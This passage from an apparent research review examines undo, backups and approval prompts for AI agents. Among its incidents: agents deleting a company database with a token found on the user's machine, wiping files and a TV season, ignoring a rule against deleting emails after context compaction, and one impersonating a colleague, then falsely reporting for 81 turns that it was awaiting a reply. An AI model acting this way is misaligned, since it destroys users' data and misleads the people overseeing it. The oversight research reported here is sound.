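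A merge compares only the text, not its meaning. If the agent had changed a price in the first paragraph and the colleague's new paragraph quoted that price, the merge would restore the old price and leave the colleague quoting the wrong one. A more cautious rule restores the snapshot only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. This protects the colleague's work but leaves the agent's mistake in place whenever someone else has changed the file.

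Similar problems arose with other kinds of data. In a Git test, the usual command for undoing the last commit (a saved set of changes) removed a colleague's newer commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place. In a database, Waghmare and Sufi had more success with a conditional undo, which restores the earlier value only if the agent's value is still there. If someone had changed it since, the newer value survived. All these tests made changes one at a time, so they don't show what happens when a colleague is typing during the rollback.

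### Outside effects and repeated requests

A rollback can restore only what the system controls. AgentRewind restores files in the agent's working folder but cannot undo network requests or changes in other services. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its account on the company's chat system "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's state would not have changed the account's name back.

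Wang and colleagues' annotations suggest that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. AgentRewind's note about the failed attempt addresses part of this problem, but only if the agent has worked out what went wrong.

Going back can also cause new harm. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, makes an unrelated mistake, and returns to a point before the payment. The restored conversation contains no record of the payment, so the agent may pay again. AgentRewind does not rerun the steps before the chosen point, but the agent can repeat the steps after it.

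Ordinary software often prevents double payments with a unique key for each request. If the payment service receives the same key twice, it charges only once. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent rewrites its request each time. If the software derives the key from the request's text, a small change in wording can produce a new key. A safer design would tie the key to something stable, such as the invoice number, and keep a record of completed payments that the rollback does not erase. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence that keeps such a record of irreversible effects and uses it to restrict what a restored agent can retry.

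### Backups that the agent can delete

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental companies, in nine seconds. The agent had run into a problem with login credentials and decided by itself to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a blog post from the hosting company Railway, that the agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of the entire account. A deletion through Railway's dashboard could have been undone for 48 hours, but the agent used a programming interface that deleted the volume immediately.

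PocketOS had backups, but Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that the latest ones were in the same volume as the data. The founder, Jer Crane, had not known this, and his most recent usable backup was three months old. Euronews's *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that rental businesses temporarily lost access to their bookings and customer records. Two days after the deletion, Crane confirmed that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

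Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to its API, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), and also delayed the deletion of backups. The delay covers the deletion of a whole volume, but not every way of losing the data inside one. Another customer wiped part of a database with a command run inside the database, and asked for the same kind of recovery in the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The customer was told that this was a very different scenario, because the snapshot that helped PocketOS was a safeguard against deleting the volume.

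Two later incidents had less reassuring outcomes. In September 2026, Claude Code reportedly deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). At that rate, a user who noticed after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,000 files. In October, an agent with access to a television production's server reportedly wiped a finished season weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that the deletion erased months of work and that the show could not air. It is unclear how much the owners recovered in either case.

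A backup dependably protects against an agent's mistakes only if nothing within the agent's reach can delete it. That reach includes any credentials the agent might find on the user's computer, even ones it is not supposed to use, like the token PocketOS's agent found and used. The owner also needs to try restoring the backup now and then, to avoid discovering in an emergency that the latest usable copy is three months old.

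### Whether easy undo changes what people delegate

People who know they can undo an agent's work may give it riskier tasks or check its results less carefully. None of the studies described here measures this effect directly, and the tests of AgentRewind and YoloFS did not involve users. A direct test would give undo to only some users, then compare which tasks the two groups handed over and how carefully they checked the results.

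More delegation is not necessarily a bad outcome. A task that would be over-delegation when mistakes are permanent may be reasonable when the user can reverse them cheaply. Checking less can be sensible too when mistakes are cheap to repair. Whether total harm rises depends on how many mistakes the undo really covers:

expected loss per task = p × [u × R + (1 − u) × L]

Here p is the chance of a mistake, u is the share of mistakes that the user can undo, R is the cost of undoing one, and L is the loss from a mistake that the user cannot undo. Suppose one task in a hundred goes wrong and a permanent mistake costs 2,000 dollars. Without undo, the expected loss is 20 dollars per task. If undo fixes 90% of mistakes at a cost of 10 dollars each, the expected loss falls to 2.09 dollars, and the user could delegate nine times as many similar tasks and still lose less in total. If undo fixes only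 half of mistakes, the expected loss is 10.05 dollars, and delegating twice as many tasks cancels the benefit.

The greater danger is that users overestimate u. Crane believed he had recent backups, and a user who sees an undo button may assume it also covers emails and payments. An interface could reduce this risk by showing users, before they hand over the task, which of the agent's actions the button can reverse and for how long.

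## Asking the user to approve each action

An action can't be undone once a client has read the email or a payment has settled. For such actions, a designer can have the agent show the user what it is about to do and wait for approval. Approval prompts are simple to build and would stop most serious mistakes if users read and understood every one, but much of the evidence suggests that they don't.

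### From a proposed call to an answer

OpenAI's developer documentation gives the example of a support agent with a tool for cancelling orders. The developer marks the tool as needing approval. When a user asks the agent to cancel order 123, the model proposes a call to the tool, but the software pauses the run before the call goes through. The application can then show the user a description of the proposed action, and the tool cancels the order only if the user approves.

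An approval should apply only to the call the user saw. Otherwise the agent could get approval to cancel order 123 and then cancel order 132. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, prevents this by saving the tool's name and inputs before requesting approval. After an approval, the software resumes from the saved call, so the model can't rewrite it. After a refusal, the agent receives the approver's reason and can pass it on to the user. The agent can work on other tasks while it waits for an answer.

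Saving the inputs fixes the wording of a command but not its effects, as with the setup script that Zhong and colleagues describe.

The number of prompts depends on what triggers them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 production systems that ask for approval during a task, and most of them ask about single commands or calls. Some systems ask only when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns or when the user's standing rules require it. Asking about each command shows the user exactly what will run, but it produces many prompts. Letting one answer cover every use of a tool reduces the number of prompts, but the user then approves calls that the agent has not yet proposed.

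### Enforced stops and instructions to ask first

When the software holds each call until the user approves it, the model cannot skip the approval step, as it could if it were only instructed to ask first. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) points out that a model may still suggest a forbidden action in its text, but the action does not run. This guarantee holds only if every call goes through the software's check and the rules for that check are correct.

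Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested an instruction of this kind by asking an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), the software compacted it, replacing the history with a summary. A scripted user then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

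The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Keeping the instruction in context therefore makes deletions much less likely but does not prevent them. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model well behind today's best, so these rates may not apply to stronger agents.

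More capable models lose instructions too. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave long programming tasks to several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On average, the first summary left out about one of the task's three rules, and the tenth left out about two. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but a rule the user typed may exist only in the conversation. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Summer Yue also attributed the deletion of her inbox to an instruction lost in a summary, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced.

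Instructions remain useful for requests that are hard to turn into a software rule, such as "ask me before you reply to anyone who sounds upset". Problems arise when a user mistakes an instruction or a setting for an enforced stop. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking when one of its permissions was set to "Needs approval", for instance by creating an email draft. A draft is harmless, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect a prompt every time.

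### A dangerous command among routine prompts

An enforced stop ensures that the question reaches the user, but the user can still answer it wrongly. Anthropic's August 2026 study of 1,053 paid testers, mentioned earlier, measured how often they approved a clearly dangerous command that replaced one routine prompt. The testers worked in a test environment, where nothing dangerous ran, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Anthropic also tested the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode on the same commands.

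The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check stopped 89%. The check stopped 937 commands on its own, and adding the testers' refusals would have raised that only to 943.

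Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Those who had already seen 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time, while the check's rate stayed about the same. In the earlier break-even example, where one action in a hundred is wrong and each prompt costs 50 cents, this drop means a wrong action must cost about $1,000, rather than about $294, for prompting to pay for itself.

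Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but so could differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the comparison is between different people, not the same person over a long session. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

People are probably more careful with their own work than the testers were. The testers had no code to lose, and some may have assumed they could do no damage in a study. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes the same problem in earlier laboratory research on browser warnings. In one experiment, 53% of participants clicked through a security warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those who logged in with their own details did. In another, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through.

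Other features of Anthropic's study made the testers' job easier than a real user's. The command was clearly dangerous, whereas a real mistake may be an ordinary command aimed at the wrong folder. Real agents also propose disastrous commands much less often than once per session, so users have less reason to look out for them.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the study when it announced that auto mode would become the default. An independent replication with developers working on their own projects would be more convincing. It should also record how often people refuse harmless commands. Anthropic measured the check's false blocks in separate tests but gives no equivalent figure for the testers. Still, people's catch rate on their own projects would have to be more than six times as high to match the check's, and the artificial setting seems unlikely to explain a gap of that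 size.

### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone cannot show it, because most of the actions are harmless and should be approved.

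Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times and three of the actions are unwanted. A careful user who refuses only those three approves 97% of the actions, and so does a user who refuses three at random, but the second user stops on average only 3% of the unwanted actions. A researcher has to know which actions were unwanted to tell these users apart, which is why the study with the planted command is more informative than millions of ordinary approvals.

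Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A plan appears less often than a command prompt, describes the work in ordinary language, and comes when changes are still easy to make. But a user may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, so the 39% does not measure how often users catch unsafe plans. Users reject plans more often than commands partly because plans need revising more often, and perhaps also because users read them more closely.

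Developers' own accounts suggest that many approvals get little thought. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Careful code review is a poor substitute for reading approval prompts, because a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code.

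In the same survey, 70% of developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and click through more prompts.

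Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so they are probably less careful than these figures suggest. Salerno and colleagues also describe the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

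Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. If a tired user has approved 40 similar commands, software that then stops asking about them may be learning from the user's fatigue.

### Browser warnings and consent dialogs

In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests, and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary, made people less likely to agree. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking, presumably because they had clicked through so many compulsory ones. An AI agent's approval prompt that looks the same for harmless and disastrous commands could easily teach the same habit.

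Users often heed warnings, however. Akhawe and Felt recorded people's responses to more than 25 million security warnings in the Firefox and Chrome browsers. Users clicked through only 7.2% of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and 23.2% of Chrome's. They were less cautious when the browser could not verify a site's identity, clicking through 33.0% of those warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

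The gap between the two browsers suggests that design matters, although this was not a controlled experiment. Firefox's identity warning showed a picture of a policeman and used the word "untrusted". Firefox could also remember a user's decision about a site, which spared people repeated warnings. Chrome, however, blocked some important sites outright when they had identity errors, so its figures left out cases in which users would probably have been careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Better evidence came later, when Google redesigned Chrome's identity warning and the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

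Requiring more clicks to dismiss a warning did not seem to help much. Firefox's malware warning took one click to dismiss and Chrome's took two, yet Chrome's users dismissed theirs more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see the warning, and that further clicks don't change their decision.

They also found signs of warning fatigue. The most common identity error made up 56% of Chrome's identity warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of them. For expired certificates, a rarer error, they clicked through 57.4% and took longer to do so. A warning's reliability may matter as well as its frequency. Malware warnings were almost always right, whereas an identity warning often meant only that someone had misconfigured a website. If so, an approval prompt before every command would probably be very ineffective, because nearly all the commands are harmless.

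### The cost of asking

Claude Code originally asked by default before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this prevented users from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

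Reviewing 60 approval prompts takes half an hour at 30 seconds each. At three seconds each it takes three minutes, but that is rarely enough time to understand an unfamiliar command. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that approvals defeat the purpose of a fast agent because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Supervision is also tiring. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of respondents reported both.

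Some users switch the approval prompts off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them off. This also removes the prompts that would have been worth reading.

### Prompts for high-stakes actions

Although Anthropic would otherwise like users to rely on its automated check, it still advises them to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business and its customers depend on. Its engineers also wrote that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action carefully.

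One reason to ask the user is that they know what they meant. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An outside reviewer would have to guess whether that was the right job, but the user could immediately recognise a wrong name if the approval prompt showed it.

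Adding a prompt to an automated check is worthwhile only when the stakes are fairly high. At the rates in Anthropic's study, the check lets through 11% of dangerous commands, and people stop about 5% of those. In the break-even example, asking a person about everything the check allows is worthwhile only if a wrong action would cost more than about $8,700. That figure is rough because it depends on six refusals and ignores good actions that people refuse by mistake. If people stopped half of the dangerous commands the check lets through, the figure would fall to about $900. Losing a live database could easily cost more than either amount, while a bad edit to a draft would not.

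In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

People are not reliably more careful when the work is important, though. Wu and colleagues' sample included 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven kinds of action, these developers reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or production changes unread. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they decide.

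## Making users think before they approve

A user who approves a dangerous action may have lacked the facts to recognise the danger, or may have had them but not thought about them. Designers can address the first problem by showing better evidence, and the second by making approval take more effort. Showing better evidence has had more promising results so far. Adding effort has had mixed results, and in one hospital trial it changed decisions so strongly that some patients had to wait for drugs they needed.

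### Showing what an action would do

An ordinary approval prompt shows only the next step, which can look harmless when the problem lies in an earlier one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending it would break the user's rule. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the problem here, but a careless agent could make the same mistake, and the user would see the same prompt.

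Their alternative, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, puts the missing facts on one screen. It quotes the user's original restriction word for word and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. Just above the buttons, it states the combined effect of the agent's steps, which is that the auditor would receive an attachment the agent built from raw invoice rows. The statement doesn't label this a violation, so the user still has to compare it with the restriction. Each claim links to supporting records from software that monitors the agent's tool calls, so the evidence doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

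Hossain and colleagues tested four designs on 80 volunteers, 20 per design. Each participant made 12 decisions, 960 in total, and half of the proposed actions were unsafe.

| Design | What the user sees | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The description and the tool call's exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
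| Full log | The exact inputs, the user's original instructions and all events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the full log, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the plain prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger. The difference between the ledger and the log is statistically uncertain. After adjustment, it was 7.9 points in the ledger's favour, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The evidence that the ledger saves time compared with the log, about five seconds per decision, is slightly firmer.

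The ledger did not help when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such actions with the log and the same number with the ledger. A single sentence may be too short to explain how restricted data passed through three or four files.

The ledger also took 17 seconds longer per decision than the plain prompt, and participants refused 14.2% of harmless actions instead of 8.3%. In the earlier break-even example, where one action in a hundred is wrong and the user's time is worth $60 an hour, the extra time costs about 28 cents per decision. Switching from the plain prompt to the ledger would then be worthwhile if a wrong action cost more than about $91. If refusing a harmless action loses $25 of value, the threshold rises to about $560.

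Real users would probably catch fewer unsafe actions than these participants, who met one every second time and so had good reason to keep reading. Even the plain prompt stopped 45% of unsafe actions in this study, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's. The volunteers were also unpaid, and Hossain and colleagues do not report whether they assigned people to the designs at random.

The participants always saw correct statements about what an action would do, but real monitoring software makes mistakes. In a separate test on 120 violations, the software behind the ledger detected 107, missed seven, and flagged the other six as lacking enough evidence to judge. A user could easily take a reassuring statement about one of the seven missed violations as proof that the action was safe. Hossain and colleagues recommend a further study in which people see deliberately wrong or incomplete statements.

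### Faster review and false confidence

Many agents show users a trace, a record of the steps the agent took and its reasons for them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how people use traces to find mistakes. The agent used a web browser, and an interface called Magentic-UI listed its actions alongside summaries and screenshots.

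In the first study, 12 people asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and guessed it. Three of those users noticed the guess, but none of them worked out the right answer. Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

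The second study compared shorter ways of presenting a trace. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements plus a list of the agent's assumptions. This comparison is rough because the designs used different tasks. Participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price in one of them.

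For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist and assumptions to the full trace, with links to the supporting text and screenshots. Another 12 people judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary trace. They were right 77% of the time with the new design and 73% with the ordinary trace, a difference of two answers out of 48. They took an average of 230 seconds to reject a wrong answer with the new design, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new design, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

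All of these estimates are imprecise because there were so few participants. The interval for the time saving includes the possibility of no effect, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it. Participants could also use the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the designs.

The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers filled it in from the agent's account, so when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the user saw a green tick. The ledger avoids this problem by drawing on recorded tool calls. Participants' confidence also matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the full log. However, recorded tool calls can show that an agent opened a price page but not that it chose the right price.

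Listing the agent's assumptions can help users catch that kind of mistake because they may know something the agent doesn't. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay different prices. Only two participants noticed. An approval prompt for buying the passes could show this assumption beside the total, and a Seattle family would spot the error.

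### Asking users to do some of the reasoning

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think analytically before continuing. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve this purpose. Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in a 2021 study. Their designs held back information or had people commit to a judgement before they saw the AI's recommendation. These designs reduced overreliance, the tendency to accept AI advice when it is wrong, more than explanations did. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating.

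An agent's plan is a natural place to try this, because it shows how the agent has understood the task. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft that an AI had prepared. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step, and the draft carried the error over. Each participant worked under one of four conditions:

- **Assumptions:** The participant chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in it.
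- **What if:** The participant picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** The participant answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
- **None:** The participant simply clicked a button to proceed.

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group. The difference between them was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked the button. This is some evidence that the assumptions question is better than the what-if question, but much weaker evidence that asking a question is better than not asking one. Answering both questions did not significantly reduce overreliance either, although participants rated the pair as more helpful than either question alone.

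In an adjusted analysis, the group asked the assumptions question gave less accurate feedback than the group asked no question, but the raw averages show the opposite. The adjusted analysis also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors, so Ghosh and colleagues may have coded accuracy backwards in it. If they did, the adjusted result would favour the assumptions question.

The questions did not noticeably increase overall workload, though participants found the two questions together more mentally demanding than the assumptions question alone. In separate interviews, one person described skimming a draft without knowing how to check it. The assumptions question led them back to a particular step, where they saw that the AI had relied on information that wasn't in the source material. However, all of these tasks involved reviewing text, and nobody had to decide whether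 an agent should delete a file or send a payment.

Other trials of cognitive forcing have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The failure was most marked among people with a low need for cognition, a trait that reflects how willing someone is to do optional mental work. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also notes earlier evidence that people high in this trait benefit more from cognitive forcing, so extra questions may be least helpful to the users who need them most.

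Poonsiriwong and colleagues also compared a plain warning with one that required a written response. Their software monitored a chatbot for manipulative replies and alerted the user when it detected one. Without any warning, participants followed 71.7% of the chatbot's slanted recommendations. A plain warning reduced this to 53.7%. When users also had to write a response, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. The experiment found no sign that adding a written response improved on the plain warning, but with 150 people spread over five groups, it could have missed a modest benefit.

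Forcing users to reason probably works best when the question is hard to answer without looking at the action. If an agent is about to delete a folder, the user can easily type "yes" to "Are you sure this is right?" without checking. "Which of these files do you still need?" is harder to answer by habit, although a user who sees it 40 times a day may find a stock answer for that too.

### A drug alert that was hard to override

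Hospital software warns clinicians when they order drugs that interact dangerously, but clinicians often override the warnings. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a much stronger form of friction in a randomised trial published in 2010. Their alert covered only the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in people who take warfarin. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls the alert a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

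The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the nearly hard stop or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the nearly hard stop and 20 of 148 (13.5%) with the usual practice. At the usual rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the nearly hard stop apparently led them to drop roughly 85 more.

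The university's ethics board ended the trial early, after six months, because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None came to harm, according to Penn Medicine, but there was about one important delay for every 21 extra orders that clinicians dropped. The main result is about prescribing, so it doesn't show how many cases of bleeding the alert prevented or whether preventing them would have justified the delays.

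The measure of success also hid the problem, because the trial counted it as a desirable response when a clinician gave up on a drug that the patient needed. A company that judged an agent's approval prompts by how often users refuse would make the same mistake. The ethics board had at first rejected the trial because its members thought the alert would so obviously work that giving some patients only the usual protection would be unethical.

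Less severe alerts can also change what clinicians do. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviews 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. Most of the studies that followed patients also reported benefits for them. Strom's trial was among the exceptions. In another, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

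The nearly hard stop probably made some clinicians reconsider the combination, but others may have dropped the order without thinking harder about it, because certifying it was too much trouble. The delays are what one would expect if the trouble put some clinicians off. A second click, as in the browser warnings described earlier, is presumably too little trouble to put many people off.

A stop this strong suits agent actions that are almost never right and can safely wait. If an agent proposes deleting a company's only backup, the user loses little by having to type the backup's name and explain why it should be deleted. The same procedure would be a poor choice for freezing a stolen bank card, because the thief can keep spending while the user fills in the form.

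### Friction at chosen points

Mitchell and colleagues argue for adding friction only where a decision needs human judgement. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are to step in when something goes wrong. In their view, people who supervise agents all day gradually lose the skills that supervision requires.

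They propose several kinds of friction. Users can record their own decision before seeing the agent's, so that the agent's suggestion doesn't become the starting point. In the earlier example of an agent told to "cancel my job", the user would name the job before the agent displayed its choice. Users can also decide whether to see the agent's suggestion. At high-stakes moments, the system can ask the user what assumption their approval rests on. Before a consequential action, it can require explicit verification and offer a choice between alternatives instead of a yes-or-no question.

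One reason to use extra questions selectively is the time they take. In the break-even example, a question that takes an extra minute and raises the catch rate by 20 percentage points is worth asking only if a wrong action would cost more than $500. Adding it to all 60 prompts in a long session would take another hour, most of it spent on actions that could do far less damage.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry about developers training agents on users' approvals. A tired user may approve whatever comes with a fluent, confident summary. Training could then reward agents for writing summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even rarer. The risk is plausible, but this is a position paper with no new experiment to show that it is happening.

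One of the objections they answer is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. It is fair to reject the comparison with search engines, but some of their evidence for lasting mental decline comes from self-reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which measures how well people judge an agent's actions.

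Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but note that explanations can increase unjustified trust, as may have happened with the green ticks. Better displays also can't relieve exhaustion or supply missing expertise, so Mitchell and colleagues want employers to provide breaks, rotate staff and have people regularly do the work without AI. Even so, the largest improvement in the ledger study came from giving people more facts, which suggests that better tools can still help a lot.

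The third objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at aligning AI systems with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on progress nobody has yet demonstrated, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. Automated checks are a more immediate challenge to human oversight, because even imperfect ones can outperform a tired person. Mitchell and colleagues recommend them for properties that can be checked without judgement, which would leave people fewer prompts to think about.

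They also concede that users may dislike systems that make them work harder, so a designer needs to know whether a given piece of friction is worth the annoyance. To test this, an employer can use one of their proposals and plant known errors among an agent's proposed actions, then record how many of the errors people catch, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results in performance reviews. If staff agree to it, a team could plant a harmless fake deletion every week or so, compare the catch rate before and after adding a new question, and drop the question if it only slows people down.

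## Choosing where in a task to stop for a check

An agent's task can run to dozens of steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report using calendar quarters, when the user meant fiscal quarters. A question at the second step would have prevented the wasted work.

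If the user has to check every step, delegating saves them little effort. Each stop also interrupts the user and delays the work, and *LHAW* (2026) points out that an agent that asks too much can lose the user's confidence. Checking only at the end avoids most of these problems, but the user may have to search the whole task for the mistake, and the agent may have to redo most of the work. Between these extremes, the designer has to decide how many checks to include and where to put them.

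### How people deal with an agent's mistakes

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks, including booking travel, filling a shopping cart and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the others. Seven disliked waiting until the end to check. Six said they were unsure when to look, even when they could take control at any time.

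Most of them dealt with mistakes in the same four stages:

- **Confirm:** The user looks at the current state and the list of actions, and decides whether everything so far is right.
- **Diagnose:** If something is wrong, the user returns to the last state they know was right and inspects each later step until they find the first error.
- **Correct:** The user tells the agent what went wrong and how to fix it.
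- **Redo:** The agent repeats the faulty step and every step after it.

Longer gaps between checks mean fewer confirmations, but diagnosing an error and redoing the work take longer because there are more steps to inspect and repeat.

### A model of when to check

Zhou and colleagues use this pattern to calculate which schedule of checks takes the least time on average. The inputs are the chance that each step succeeds if everything before it was right, and the time each of the four stages takes. They assume that once a step fails, every later state is wrong until the user finds the error.

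Suppose the user has verified the work up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. If each stage takes the same time at every step, the expected time from there to the end of the task is:

T[i, j] = confirm + P × B[j] + Σ F(m) × [(m − i) × diagnose + correct + (j − m + 1) × redo + B[m − 1]]

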